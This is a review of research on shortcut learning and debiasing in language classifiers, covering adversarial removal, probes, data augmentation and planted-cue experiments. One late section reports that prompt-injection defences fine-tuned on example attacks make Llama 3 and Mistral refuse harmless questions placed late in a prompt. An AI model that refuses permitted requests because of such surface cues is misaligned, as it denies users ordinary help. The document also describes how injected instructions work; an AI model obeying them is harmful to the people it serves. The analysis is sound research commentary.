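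Han and colleagues trained models on tweets with the same 80–20 imbalance between sentiment and race, and tested them on balanced data. They measured prediction bias as the gap between the two groups in the share of positive tweets that the model classified as positive. They also trained linear classifiers to predict race from the last hidden layer and from the model's output. All figures are averages over ten runs.

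| Training | Sentiment accuracy | Gap between groups | Race from hidden layer | Race from output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.6 | 31.8 | 85.6 | 70.1 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 68.5 | 25.1 | 66.6 | 66.2 |
| One adversary | 74.3 | 13.0 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Three adversaries | 74.1 | 12.0 | 85.3 | 63.2 |
| Orthogonal adversaries | 74.5 | 8.4 | 84.5 | 61.1 |

Orthogonal adversaries reduced the gap from 13.0 points with a single adversary to 8.4. The reduction is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. The gap for negative tweets also fell, from 28.6 points to 24.7, which is still large. Sentiment accuracy hardly changed.

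However, none of the adversarial methods removed much information about race from the hidden layer, where a linear classifier still recovered it about 84% of the time. Han and colleagues attribute this partly to their encoder, DeepMoji, which other researchers had trained on over a billion tweets. The encoder stayed fixed throughout, and only two layers on top of it were trainable. The adversaries may also have learned too slowly to keep up with the main model, because their learning rate was a tenth of the main model's.

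### Whether the model uses what remains

In the last table, nullspace projection removed far more information about race from the hidden layer than the adversaries did, but it left a gap of 25 points between the groups. The adversaries left nearly all the information in place and cut the gap by more than half. Ranking these methods by what a probe recovers would therefore give the wrong order for how fairly they treat the two groups.

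Elazar and Goldberg say that an attribute has leaked if an attacker can predict it from a classifier's representation better than chance, and they argue that classifiers trained on text probably condition on demographic attributes. Kumar and colleagues object that the representation can contain a feature that the classifier doesn't use, so leakage alone does not show that removal failed.

The objection is right that the attacker's 56% accuracy doesn't show that the classifier used race to predict sentiment. Race did not help with that task in the balanced data, so the classifier was unlikely to rely on it. But a recoverable attribute can matter even when the current classifier ignores it. It is a privacy problem for anyone who shares the vectors, and a new classifier later trained on the same encoder may use it.

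An adversary that performs at chance is poor evidence that the model does not use the attribute. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, chance performance meant only that this particular adversary had failed to recover the attribute. Kumar and colleagues also proved that an encoder can retain the attribute and still leave the adversary with the same accuracy as an encoder that has removed it.

#### A score for use

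Kumar and colleagues propose measuring use through the examples on which the concept misleads. Suppose the task is to recognise contradictions and the concept is negation. Most contradictions in the training data contain a negation, and most other pairs do not. The minority group consists of the exceptions, which are contradictions without a negation and other pairs with one. The spuriousness score of a classifier $f$ is

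$$\psi(f)=\left|\,1-\frac{\text{Acc}_f(S_{\min})}{\text{Acc}^{*}(S_{\min})}\right|$$

where $\text{Acc}_f(S_{\min})$ is its accuracy on the minority group and $\text{Acc}^{*}(S_{\min})$ is that of a clean classifier. To get a clean classifier, Kumar and colleagues train on examples that all have the same value of the concept, such as hypotheses without any negation, so that the concept cannot help to predict the label.

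If the clean classifier gets 80% of the minority group right and an ordinary one gets 60%, the ordinary classifier's score is $|1-60/80|=0.25$. If adversarial training raises its accuracy to 72%, the score falls to 0.10.

However, the score depends on more than how much a classifier uses the concept. A classifier that guesses at random would get 50% of the minority group right and score 0.375, even though it doesn't use the concept at all. One with 88% accuracy on that group would score 0.10, the same as one with 72%, because the formula counts only the size of the difference. The clean classifier is also an imperfect standard for examples with a negation, since its training data contained none. It makes sense to read the score together with ordinary accuracy.

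Kumar and colleagues checked the score against a more direct measure on synthetic text, where they could change the concept in a sentence and see how much the prediction changed. The two measures correlated at 0.83 in one setting and 0.95 in another. That is encouraging, but the p-values imply only about six data points in each setting, and nobody can make such clean edits to most real text.

#### What adversarial training did to the score

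Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on three real tasks, each with its own concept: contradiction in MultiNLI (negation), mention detection (gender) and sentiment (race). They varied how often the concept agreed with the task label, from 50% (no correlation) upwards. They tried adversarial strengths from 0.00001 to 2 and reported the one that reduced the score most without hurting task accuracy. This choice favours the method.

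On MultiNLI, adversarial training lowered the score at every level of correlation but left it well above zero. On the two Twitter tasks, it did not lower the score significantly. Each experiment used only 10,000 examples and three random seeds, which may be too few to detect a small benefit.

The MultiNLI experiment also shows why probe accuracy is hard to interpret when the concept and the label are correlated. After adversarial training, the probe's accuracy fell only to about the level of the correlation. If negation and contradiction agree 80% of the time, a probe can predict negation with 80% accuracy just by recognising contradictions. A clean representation would therefore give the same result as one that still contained some information about negation. Kumar and colleagues confirmed this with clean classifiers, whose probe accuracy rose with the correlation. Elazar and Goldberg avoided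 the problem by training their attackers on balanced data.

The synthetic data gave a worse result. Each sentence has ten words, and the task is to detect number words such as "fifteen". Sentences with a number word also have the word "pad" added ten times, so length becomes a shortcut. Ordinary training gave a score of zero, but adversarial training gave a positive score, which means it had taught the model to use the shortcut it was meant to remove. This happened only when Kumar and colleagues flipped 10% or 30% of the labels at random. Without that noise, both methods scored zero.

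They then started adversarial training from a classifier that did not use the concept. Its score rose on both the synthetic data and MultiNLI. The synthetic result is good evidence against the method, because ordinary training on the same data did not produce the shortcut. The MultiNLI result is weaker evidence, because the adversarial phase also trained the task classifier on data in which negation predicts contradiction, and ordinary training on such data gives an even higher score. The data might have caused the rise, not the adversary. To find out, we would need to continue ordinary training from the same clean classifier and compare the scores.

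Another way to test whether a model uses a concept is to remove the concept from the representation and see whether accuracy on the task drops. This method, called amnesic probing, usually relies on iterative nullspace projection. Kumar and colleagues applied the projection to clean classifiers, where removal should make no difference. On MultiNLI, accuracy eventually fell to chance whenever the concept and the label were correlated, because the projection removed task features along with the concept. A drop in accuracy after removal is therefore not good evidence that the model was using the concept.

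### When debiasing makes a bias easier to extract

In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) found that probes often detect more of the bias in a model's representation after debiasing. They trained BERT with product of experts, reweighting and confidence regularisation on SNLI, MultiNLI and the fact-checking dataset FEVER, with five random seeds each. These methods don't try to remove anything from the representation, so there is no reason to expect a probe to detect less of the bias afterwards. Mendelson and Belinkov did not test a gradient-reversal adversary.

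Their probes are linear classifiers that predict whether the hypothesis contains a negative word, whether all its words occur in the premise, or whether it is a subsequence of the premise. Besides accuracy, the paper reports compression, which measures how easily a probe can extract the answer. Sending 1,000 balanced yes-or-no labels takes 1,000 bits. If the probe's predictions reduce this to 250 bits, the compression is 4. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well achieves less compression, even if it ends up accurate.

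The accuracy columns in the table cover HANS examples on which the rule gives the wrong answer.

| BERT on MultiNLI | Overlap: compression | Overlap: accuracy | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained, not fine-tuned | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Eight debiased versions | 3.6–4.9 | 53.2–75.3 | 3.9–4.7 | 13.2–57.6 |

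Each debiased model got more of the misleading examples right than the model with ordinary fine-tuning, but the bias was also easier to extract from each debiased model. Ordinary fine-tuning had already made the bias much easier to extract than it was after pretraining alone.

A likely reason is that a model must detect overlap to stop relying on it. These methods give more weight to examples where the shortcut fails, and a model can treat those examples differently only if its representation separates them from the rest. Mendelson and Belinkov say that greater extractability is not necessarily bad. They also found that the debiased models encoded about as much other linguistic information, such as tense and sentence structure, as the ordinary model, so the increase was fairly specific to the bias.

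The pattern has exceptions. On SNLI, confidence regularisation reduced compression from 4.6 to 4.2 for overlap and from 5.4 to 4.4 for subsequences, while accuracy on the misleading examples rose. On FEVER, compression for negative words rose only from 2.97 to between 3.00 and 3.31, and some of that increase is within the variation between runs.

The paper's broader claim, that more successful debiasing makes bias more accessible, has weaker support. The correlation between robustness and compression was positive in six of seven combinations of dataset and bias, at 0.29 to 0.76, and −0.26 in the other. Each correlation covers only six to eight models, and none would be statistically significant at the 5% level. A better test kept the method fixed and raised the exponent of the reweighting factor from 1 to 4, and compression increased with the exponent.

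*Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) reports a similar pattern on the same three datasets. The existing debiasing methods it tested made several biases easier to extract, but its own method, DCT, made them harder. Debiasing that improves a model's behaviour therefore doesn't have to make its biases easier to extract, although it often does.

### CURE and shortcuts based on concepts

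The attributes so far were a person's demographics or a fixed list of words, but a shortcut can also be a topic. If most restaurant reviews that discuss food are favourable, a sentiment classifier may learn to treat food as a sign of a positive review. In *CURE*, Kocak, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a method for such cases, which they describe as unsupervised and independent of prior knowledge.

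CURE still needs a concept label for every training example, but the labels come from GPT-4o instead of people. GPT-4o reads each review, names its main concept in one word, such as "plot", and then merges these words into a shorter list. Developers therefore don't have to name the shortcut in advance, but CURE otherwise treats it as a known bias. To check the labels, seven people rated ten from each dataset. Kocak and colleagues report 100% agreement with the labels for the Yelp business reviews and 70% for the IMDB film reviews, but ten labels per dataset are too few to judge the rest with much confidence.

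#### How it works

The pretrained model stays frozen, and training has three main stages:

1. A concept classifier learns to predict the concept from the model's embedding of a review.
2. A small network, the content extractor, learns to transform the embedding so that the concept classifier gives every concept the same probability. A second network, the reversal network, learns to reconstruct the original embedding from the result, and the extractor is penalised when the reconstruction is poor.
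3. A further module learns to map the original embedding and its extracted version to similar vectors, and trains together with the sentiment classifier. A margin controls how similar the vectors have to be.

The reversal network stops the extractor from mapping every review to nearly the same vector, which would also make the concept classifier fail. It seems to be needed, since RoBERTa's accuracy on Yelp fell from 91.5% to 79.8% without it. Despite its name, the network is unrelated to gradient reversal.

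The second stage has two weaknesses. The published algorithm trains the concept classifier only once, before the extractor, so the extractor can learn to make that classifier fail without removing the concept. The reconstruction requirement also works against removal. If the reversal network could reconstruct the embedding perfectly, the original concept classifier would detect the concept in the reconstruction as well as before. Kocak and colleagues found that both losses converged and take this as a sign that concept and content are not fully entangled, but it could equally mean that the extractor has made the concept undetectable only to that one classifier.

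#### What it gained

Kocak and colleagues trained on reviews about the concepts most strongly associated with sentiment. They tested on held-out reviews of the same kind and on reviews about the concepts least associated with sentiment. The table shows accuracy.

| Model and dataset | Same concepts, ordinary | Same concepts, CURE | Other concepts, ordinary | Other concepts, CURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
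| DistilBERT, IMDB | 84.0 | 85.5 | 81.7 | 84.0 |
| MPNet, IMDB | 87.3 | 88.8 | 79.3 | 81.5 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 88.5 | 89.7 | 78.8 | 83.5 |
| DistilBERT, Yelp | 94.8 | 95.3 | 89.8 | 92.0 |
| MPNet, Yelp | 92.8 | 95.0 | 89.0 | 90.8 |
| RoBERTa, Yelp | 93.8 | 94.8 | 89.3 | 91.5 |

CURE improved accuracy by an average of 2.6 points on the other concepts and 1.3 points on the same ones, where the shortcut still works. If CURE only removed the shortcut, we would expect no improvement on the same concepts. About half of the 2.6-point improvement may therefore come from something more general, such as the extra trainable layers.

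The paper's headline result is that CURE raised RoBERTa's F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, by 10 points on IMDB. Accuracy rose by 4.7 points in the same test. If the test set is balanced and F1 refers to positive reviews, these figures imply that the ordinary model labelled only about 34% of reviews positive, while CURE labelled about 57% positive. Much of the gain in F1 would then come from labelling more reviews positive.

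The smaller gains are also uncertain. The accuracies of the ordinary models and CURE are all consistent with test sets of 600 IMDB reviews and 400 Yelp reviews. At those sizes, each accuracy has a standard error of roughly 1 to 1.7 points, so a single two-point difference is weak evidence. The evidence is stronger because all six differences are in the same direction.

#### What it did not test

Kocak and colleagues do not report results from a probe retrained on the extracted or final representations, so it is unknown how much of the concept a new classifier could recover. They compare CURE with focal loss, which concentrates training on difficult examples, and RAZOR, which uses a language model to rewrite the training data, but not with an adversary that uses gradient reversal. They say there are no other model-based debiasing methods, although their review of earlier work describes Stacey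 and colleagues' adversarial ensemble.

The test on other concepts also omits the most direct check, which is the classifier's accuracy on negative food reviews. A classifier that has learned to associate food with positive sentiment should misclassify those reviews, but as Kocak and colleagues describe the split, the concepts most associated with sentiment go into the training group and different ones into the test group. A higher test score shows that the classifier transfers better to new topics, but not whether it still associates food with positive sentiment.

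## Training on adversarial examples and testing on changed ones

Developers who can describe a shortcut can also add training examples in which it gives the wrong answer, without changing the encoder or the loss. Belinkov and colleagues' swapped premises were a crude version of this, because the old label was sometimes still right for the new premise. HANS pairs, by contrast, have correct labels. One pairs the premise "The doctors visited the lawyer" with the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctors". Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, so the overlap rule predicts entailment, but the lawyer may not have visited the doctors.

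Adding such pairs makes overlap a less reliable predictor of the label. By McCoy and colleagues' counts, the rule is right on 89% of the MultiNLI pairs with full overlap. Another 1,897 pairs like the one above would lower this to 50%. In 133 of the 261 exceptions already in the data, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever it sees that pattern, so they are weaker evidence against the overlap rule than the other exceptions.

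The added examples have regularities of their own, so a model that gets them right may have learned how word order affects meaning, or only how to recognise the new examples. Testing on more examples of the same kind can't show which it learned. The test has to change the examples while keeping the cue. It also has to include both labels, because a model that never answers "entailment" would get every misleading example right.

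### Thirty thousand HANS-like pairs

McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new pairs with the structure of HANS and added them to MultiNLI's 392,702 training examples. On the HANS examples where the three versions of the rule fail, BERT's accuracy rose from 16%, 4% and 16% to 100% on all three. Its MultiNLI accuracy hardly changed (84.1% before, 84.4% after). An older model that ignores word order can't represent distinctions that depend on it, so the added examples couldn't teach it those distinctions. It still got only 26% of the non-entailed cases right for the broadest rule, and its MultiNLI accuracy fell from 72.4% to 66.0%.

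A model that had memorised the templates would also score 100%, so McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments. Each left 6 of the 30 types of example out of the added data and tested the model on those 6. Across all 30 withheld types, BERT's accuracy averaged 56% on the non-entailed types, up from 12% with ordinary training, and 73% on the entailed types, down from 98%. Overall accuracy rose only from 55% to 64%.

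Results vary widely by type. The table shows seven cases in which the same experiment withheld an entailed type and a similar non-entailed type. Ordinary BERT gets at least 99% of the entailed examples right in every row.

| Withheld types | Not entailed, ordinary | Not entailed, augmented | Entailed, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases ("The judge behind the manager") | 25 | 97 | 100 |
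| Relative clauses ("the banker who the tourists saw") | 18 | 84 | 100 |
| Adverbs ("Probably", "Certainly") | 8 | 84 | 96 |
| Clauses joined by "or" and by "and" | 1 | 44 | 100 |
| Clause after a verb ("said that", "remembered that") | 22 | 98 | 43 |
| Main clause after an "unless" or "although" clause | 0 | 17 | 97 |
| Clause introduced by "unless" or "because" | 50 | 100 | 3 |

The first three rows are good evidence that BERT learned something about the task. None of the added examples began with "probably" or "certainly", yet BERT mostly recognised that "Certainly the lawyers resigned" entails that they resigned and that the same sentence with "Probably" does not. In the last row, BERT has a perfect score on the misleading examples, but the 3% next to it shows that it answered "not entailed" to almost every sentence with that structure.

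The added data can create a new shortcut, as it did with passive sentences. When the only passives in the added data were entailed ones, BERT got 0% of the non-entailed passives right. When the only passives were non-entailed, it got 0% of the entailed ones right, although BERT trained without the added data gets them all right. In both cases, it gave every passive the label that passives had in the added data.

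McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on comparisons from another dataset, such as a cat being "not more nasty than" a dog. These sentences have full word overlap but use a construction that HANS lacks. On short non-entailed examples, accuracy rose from 28% to 73%, and BERT still got every short entailed example right. On long non-entailed examples, accuracy rose only from 26% to 33%. They suggest that this is because most HANS sentences are short. BERT therefore still mostly followed the word-overlap rule in longer sentences, even though length doesn't affect whether the rule is valid.

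### How few examples are enough

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, used far fewer examples and made them from sentences in MultiNLI. Their best method takes a sentence such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", pairs it with a version in which the subject and object are swapped, and labels the pair as not entailed. They suspected that BERT already represents who did what to whom after pretraining, but that training on MultiNLI does little to make it use this information. If so, a few hundred examples should be enough to get BERT to use it, and the benefit should extend to other constructions.

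The middle column below combines their sample sizes with McCoy and colleagues' counts. Its figures are approximate because swapping subject and object sometimes changes the verb's form.

| Swapped pairs added | Full-overlap pairs that are entailed | Accuracy on non-entailed overlap cases in HANS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 28% |
| 101 | 86% | 46% |
| 405 | 76% | 71% |
| 1,215 | 59% | 73% |

With 405 added pairs, about 0.1% of the training set, accuracy was already near its peak, even though overlap still predicted entailment about three quarters of the time. BERT can therefore start using word order while the correlation remains. MultiNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. Adding scrambled sentences with random labels didn't help, which suggests that the examples have to show which feature to use instead of the cue.

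These figures are averages over 15 runs for each amount of added data and 100 runs with no added data. The baseline was 28% in these runs and 16% in McCoy and colleagues' paper, so differences of ten points between the two papers mean little.

The benefit spread, but less far than it appears from the non-entailed cases alone. The last column shows how much the average accuracy over both labels changed after adding 1,215 pairs.

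| HANS examples | Not entailed | Entailed | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | 41 → 89 | 100 → 86 | +17.0 |
| Relative clauses | 33 → 83 | 99 → 89 | +20.0 |
| Conjunctions | 45 → 81 | 83 → 66 | +9.5 |
| Passives | 1 → 13 | 100 → 67 | −10.5 |
| All examples of the unbroken-stretch rule | 5 → 23 | 99 → 85 | +2.0 |
| All examples of the grammatical-part rule | 13 → 18 | 99 → 97 | +1.5 |

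BERT became much better at prepositional phrases and relative clauses, although every added pair was a simple swap. On the two narrower versions of the rule, nearly all the apparent gain came from answering "not entailed" more often. BERT became worse overall on passives. Min and colleagues think its pretraining may not have given it a good enough representation of passives to build on. Training on 1,215 passive examples instead of swaps left accuracy on non-entailed passives at 1%.

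Min and colleagues trained every model for three passes through the data, so these gains don't come from longer training, which can also raise HANS scores.

### Distracting sentences in reading comprehension

The clearest case of a model learning the pattern of the added training data comes from question answering. In the SQuAD dataset, each question is about a Wikipedia paragraph, and the answer is a stretch of text from that paragraph. The sentence containing the answer usually resembles the question, so a model can do well by looking for similar words.

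In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) exploited this shortcut by adding to each paragraph a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. In one example, the question was which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gave the answer, John Elway. When they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", the BiDAF model changed its answer to Jeff Dean. Across 16 models, the average F1 score, which measures the word overlap between a model's answer and the correct one, fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

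They then retrained BiDAF on the original data plus automatically generated distractor sentences. They tested it on distractors of the same kind and on a changed version, which puts the distractor at the start of the paragraph rather than the end and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean".

| F1 on | Ordinary training | Training with distractors |
|---|---|---|
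| Original paragraphs | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Same kind of distractor | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Changed placement and fake answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Retraining recovered 87% of the lost F1 on the familiar distractors but only 12% on the changed ones. Jia and Liang conclude that the model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. Neither rule requires the model to notice that the distractor is about a different game.

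#### Varying the distractors

In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) tried to remove both rules from the training data. They inserted each distractor at a random place and drew its fake answer from all the SQuAD answers of the same type, so a false city could be any city in that set. They used a stronger version of BiDAF, and 20% of the examples in both augmented training sets below contained distractors.

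| F1 on | Ordinary training | Fixed distractors | Varied distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 84.65 | 83.76 | 83.49 |
| Distractor last | 42.45 | 79.55 | 76.95 |
| Distractor first | 41.46 | 51.96 | 77.45 |
| Distractor in a random place | 40.48 | 59.03 | 76.02 |
| Distractor first, new fake answers | 41.96 | 46.85 | 77.06 |

For the model trained on fixed distractors, moving the distractor from the end to the start lowered the score by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it by another 5.1. The model had therefore mainly learned the distractor's position. A separate experiment varied only where distractors were placed in training. The model trained with distractors always first scored 79.8 when the test distractor came first and 60.2 when it came last. The model trained with them always in the middle scored 74.3 and 74.7 on the same two tests, although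 neither put the distractor in the middle, probably because "ignore the first sentence" and "ignore the last sentence" were no longer useful rules in training.

The varied training worked better, but the tests vary the same two features that the training randomised, both of which Jia and Liang had already identified. All the distractors still come from rules that alter the question and insert a fake answer. The results show that developers can remove a pattern from adversarial data once they have noticed it. It is unknown how the model would handle a different kind of distraction.

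The model also still scored 6.5 points lower on paragraphs with familiar distractors than on the original paragraphs. Wang and Bansal reduced this gap by telling the model which words in the question had synonyms or antonyms in the paragraph, and vice versa. This raised F1 on the familiar distractors to 78.9 with adversarial training, but only from 42.5 to 44.6 without it. As with BERT and word order, the model needed both the information and training examples that made it useful.

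### A gap in the data or a weakness in the model

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned this kind of training into a diagnostic test. They take a model that does badly on a challenge set, train it further on a small number of examples from that set, and measure its accuracy on both the original and the challenge data again. They distinguish three outcomes:

| After fine-tuning | Interpretation | Challenge sets |
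|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is high on both | The original data lacked such examples | Word overlap, negation |
| Neither accuracy changes | The model has a weakness | Spelling errors, length mismatch |
| Accuracy on the original data falls | The two datasets conflict | Numerical reasoning, distractors in SQuAD |

Both NLI models used architectures older than BERT. One of them needed only 100 examples to close over 90% of the gap on word overlap and negation. Neither model improved much on spelling errors, and a version that read individual letters did no better. On the SQuAD distractors, 400 examples closed more than 60% of BiDAF's gap but lowered its score on the original data by 7%. Liu and colleagues think BiDAF probably exploited the fixed position of the distractor.

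High accuracy on both the original data and the negation set doesn't establish that a model has learned to handle negation. The negation set adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. A model can close the accuracy gap between the two sets by learning to ignore that phrase, without learning anything about negation elsewhere. Its accuracy on the original data wouldn't fall, because the phrase hardly ever occurs there. To find out what the model had learned, we would need to test it with a different irrelevant negation, such as "and no circle is square".

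A model may need to learn very little to do well on the numerical reasoning set. With 100 examples, the same model closed the entire gap, but Liu and colleagues doubted that it had learned arithmetic. They found that three hand-written rules could score above 80%. For instance, 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral. In this case, the model's loss of accuracy on the original data was a useful warning that it might have learned such shortcuts.

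Pretrained models can also gain accuracy on one dataset while losing it on another. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa on 100 to 300 altered examples of a task in which the premise is a table. Accuracy rose on difficult altered examples and fell on the original test sets.

### Larger language models

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes behaviour in Llama 3 and Mistral that closely resembles the last-sentence rule. The researchers studied defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes. Two of these defences, StruQ and SecAlign, fine-tune the model on example attacks, which often come late in the prompt. The researchers put two harmless exam questions from the MMLU benchmark into one prompt and measured how often the model refused each.

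| Model and training | Refused first question | Refused second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Both questions were equally harmless, so position made the difference. Adding a single word that is common in attacks also increased refusals of harmless prompts by up to 50%, while adding comparable technical words did not. Some of the refusals may be close to what the defences are meant to do, since ignoring a second instruction is often right when it comes from an attacker. Unlike Jia and Liang's experiment, this one puts harmless text where attacks usually occur, so it measures false alarms and not whether the defences miss attacks elsewhere.

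Training on distractions has had better results in mathematics. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated word problems and added quantities that the solution doesn't need. Fine-tuning on problems with many of these quantities improved accuracy, even on problems outside the training distribution. But models trained on problems with two to seven steps did much worse on problems that needed more than seven. The training and test problems came from the same generator, so the results are evidence about longer problems and different amounts of distraction, but not about new kinds of distraction.

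*Seirênes* (2026) uses a stricter design. It trains a model on distractions that change as training proceeds, then tests it on distractions generated with separate prompts. Some of these are added to multiple-choice questions on subjects other than mathematics. In these tests, it measures how much the distractions lower accuracy, which helps separate robustness from general improvement at the task.

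## Experiments with one targeted and one hidden shortcut

A model that ignores distractors wherever they appear may have started using another cue instead. Checking this requires knowing every cue in the data, which is rarely possible with natural text. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) therefore planted two shortcuts in the same training data, trained models against one of them and measured how much the models relied on each.

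### Six tasks with two planted cues

Each task is a yes-or-no question about a pair of sequences. Three tasks use lists of ten numbers, which limits the influence of what BERT learned about language in pretraining. The three questions are whether the first number is greater in one list than in the other (greater number), whether the sum of the first five numbers is greater (sum numbers), and whether either of those sums is divisible by 7, 11 or 13 (factorisation).

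The other three tasks use English sentences. Lexical inference requires telling synonyms from antonyms, and logical inference requires checking a statement built with "and" and "or" against a list of people. Commonsense inference requires working out who a pronoun refers to. For example, given the premise "The sniper shot the terrorist because he had orders", the model has to decide whether "he" is the sniper.

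The targeted cue is a single word or number. In lexical inference, sentences normally follow the pattern "What the group hate most is the illness". Ravichander and colleagues changed "hate" to "like" in some entailed pairs and to "love" in some non-entailed ones. The hidden cue is an overlap between the two sentences in a pair. In some pairs, both sentences open with "What we think" or "What we believe", and the openings match only if the pair is entailed. The number tasks have equivalent cues.

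They then trained BERT normally and with reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularisation. They gave the last three methods information about the targeted cue only. In the test data, neither cue is related to the right answer. The reliance score for a cue is the share of examples on which the model gives the answer the cue points to, so 0.5 means no reliance and 1 means the model always follows the cue.

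### What replaced the targeted cue

Ordinary models followed the targeted cue on 85% to 99% of examples, depending on the task. Reweighting reduced this to between 47.4% and 50.1% on all six tasks, and product of experts did about as well. The table shows reliance on the hidden cue, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Ordinary | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
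| Greater number | 0.534 | 0.590 | 0.603 | 0.587 |
| Sum numbers | 0.606 | 0.904 | 0.627 | 0.563 |
| Factorisation | 0.687 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.760 |
| Lexical inference | 0.750 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.825 |
| Logical inference | 0.637 | 0.904 | 0.746 | 0.627 |
| Commonsense inference | 0.727 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.652 |

Reweighting and product of experts increased reliance on the hidden cue in every task. On factorisation and commonsense inference, where BERT never learned the task itself, the hidden cue came to determine almost every answer.

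Confidence regularisation lowered reliance on the hidden cue on three tasks, though by only 0.01 on logical inference, so Ravichander and colleagues overstate their findings when they write that debiasing "consistently increases" this reliance. They also write that on the two hardest tasks, models trained with this method learn neither the hidden cue nor the task. That fits the results for commonsense inference but not for factorisation, where reliance on the hidden cue rose from 0.687 to 0.760.

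Confidence regularisation lowered reliance on the hidden cue on three tasks, but these were also the three on which it left the most reliance on the targeted cue. On commonsense inference, for example, the model still followed the targeted cue on 68% of examples. Sum numbers was the only task on which reliance on both cues fell below 0.6, and accuracy there on examples without either cue fell from 83.0% to 76.8%.

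#### Why ordinary tests would miss it

On logical inference, after reweighting, BERT correctly answered 99.7% of examples that contained neither cue, and its reliance on the targeted cue was 0.492. Developers who tested only for general ability and the shortcut they knew about would have found nothing wrong, so they could easily have overlooked the hidden cue.

Yet the model's hidden reliance was 0.904. The hidden cue points to the right answer on half of the test examples, so those examples can contribute at most 0.5. The model must therefore also have followed the cue on at least 81% of the other half, where it points to the wrong answer. The model could do the task almost perfectly, but it usually followed the hidden cue when there was one.

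#### New learning or a cue that was already there

The increase could occur even if debiasing taught the model no new shortcut, because the hidden score averages over examples with and without the targeted cue. Suppose half the examples have the targeted cue, and an ordinary model follows that cue when it is present and the hidden cue otherwise. Its hidden score would be 0.5 on the first half and 1 on the second, or 0.75 overall, which matches the ordinary model's actual score on lexical inference. A debiased model that follows the hidden cue on all the examples would score 1, even if it had learned nothing new about that cue.

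Under either explanation, the hidden cue determines more of the answers users get, but the two explanations suggest different tests. If an ordinary model already uses the hidden cue whenever the targeted one is absent, developers could remove the targeted cue from the test examples and detect the problem before debiasing.

In further experiments on lexical inference, Ravichander and colleagues mislabelled some training examples. With more wrong labels, models trained normally or with confidence regularisation relied more on the targeted cue, while models trained with the other methods relied more on the hidden one. Deleting all training examples that contained the targeted cue led to the most reliance on the hidden cue. Larger training sets made reweighting and product of experts more effective against the targeted cue.

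### Removing the only shortcut

Ravichander and colleagues repeated the experiment without the hidden cue to test whether displacement was the only problem. If it were, developers could solve it by finding every shortcut. Reweighting and product of experts again brought reliance on the targeted cue to about 0.5. The table shows accuracy on examples without that cue.

| Task | Ordinary | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
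|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 86.7 | 95.5 | 95.2 | 79.6 |
| Sum numbers | 85.3 | 83.2 | 69.8 | 79.0 |
| Factorisation | 50.1 | 50.0 | 50.2 | 49.9 |
| Lexical inference | 72.1 | 68.4 | 70.7 | 65.8 |
| Logical inference | 99.9 | 90.0 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| Commonsense inference | 50.3 | 51.6 | 52.8 | 50.0 |

Accuracy improved clearly only on the greater number task, and it stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing on factorisation and commonsense inference. A debiasing method removes one way to lower the training loss, but it doesn't give the model new information about the task or make the task easier to learn. It can also make a model worse at a task it had learned, as reweighting did on logical inference.

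Ravichander and colleagues conclude that complex tasks such as commonsense reasoning may need new learning paradigms. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the tasks also differ in the amount of training data, with 20,000 examples for logical inference and 2,080 for commonsense inference.

Their own measure of difficulty points to the same problem. It is based on the number of bits needed to transmit the labels, like the compression measure that Mendelson and Belinkov used for probes. If the model learns nothing, 476 labels take about 476 bits. Logical inference took 477 bits and commonsense inference took 480, so the two tasks look equally hard with so few examples. Yet BERT solved logical inference almost perfectly after training on the full set, so it might have failed at commonsense inference because it had too little data.

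### What should carry over to gradient reversal

The study tested reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularisation. It did not test gradient reversal, so it provides no direct evidence about how an adversary would affect a hidden shortcut.

The incentive to use the hidden cue should carry over, because it comes from the training data. Removing one cue can make the other more useful for predicting the label, as in the earlier calculation with two cues.

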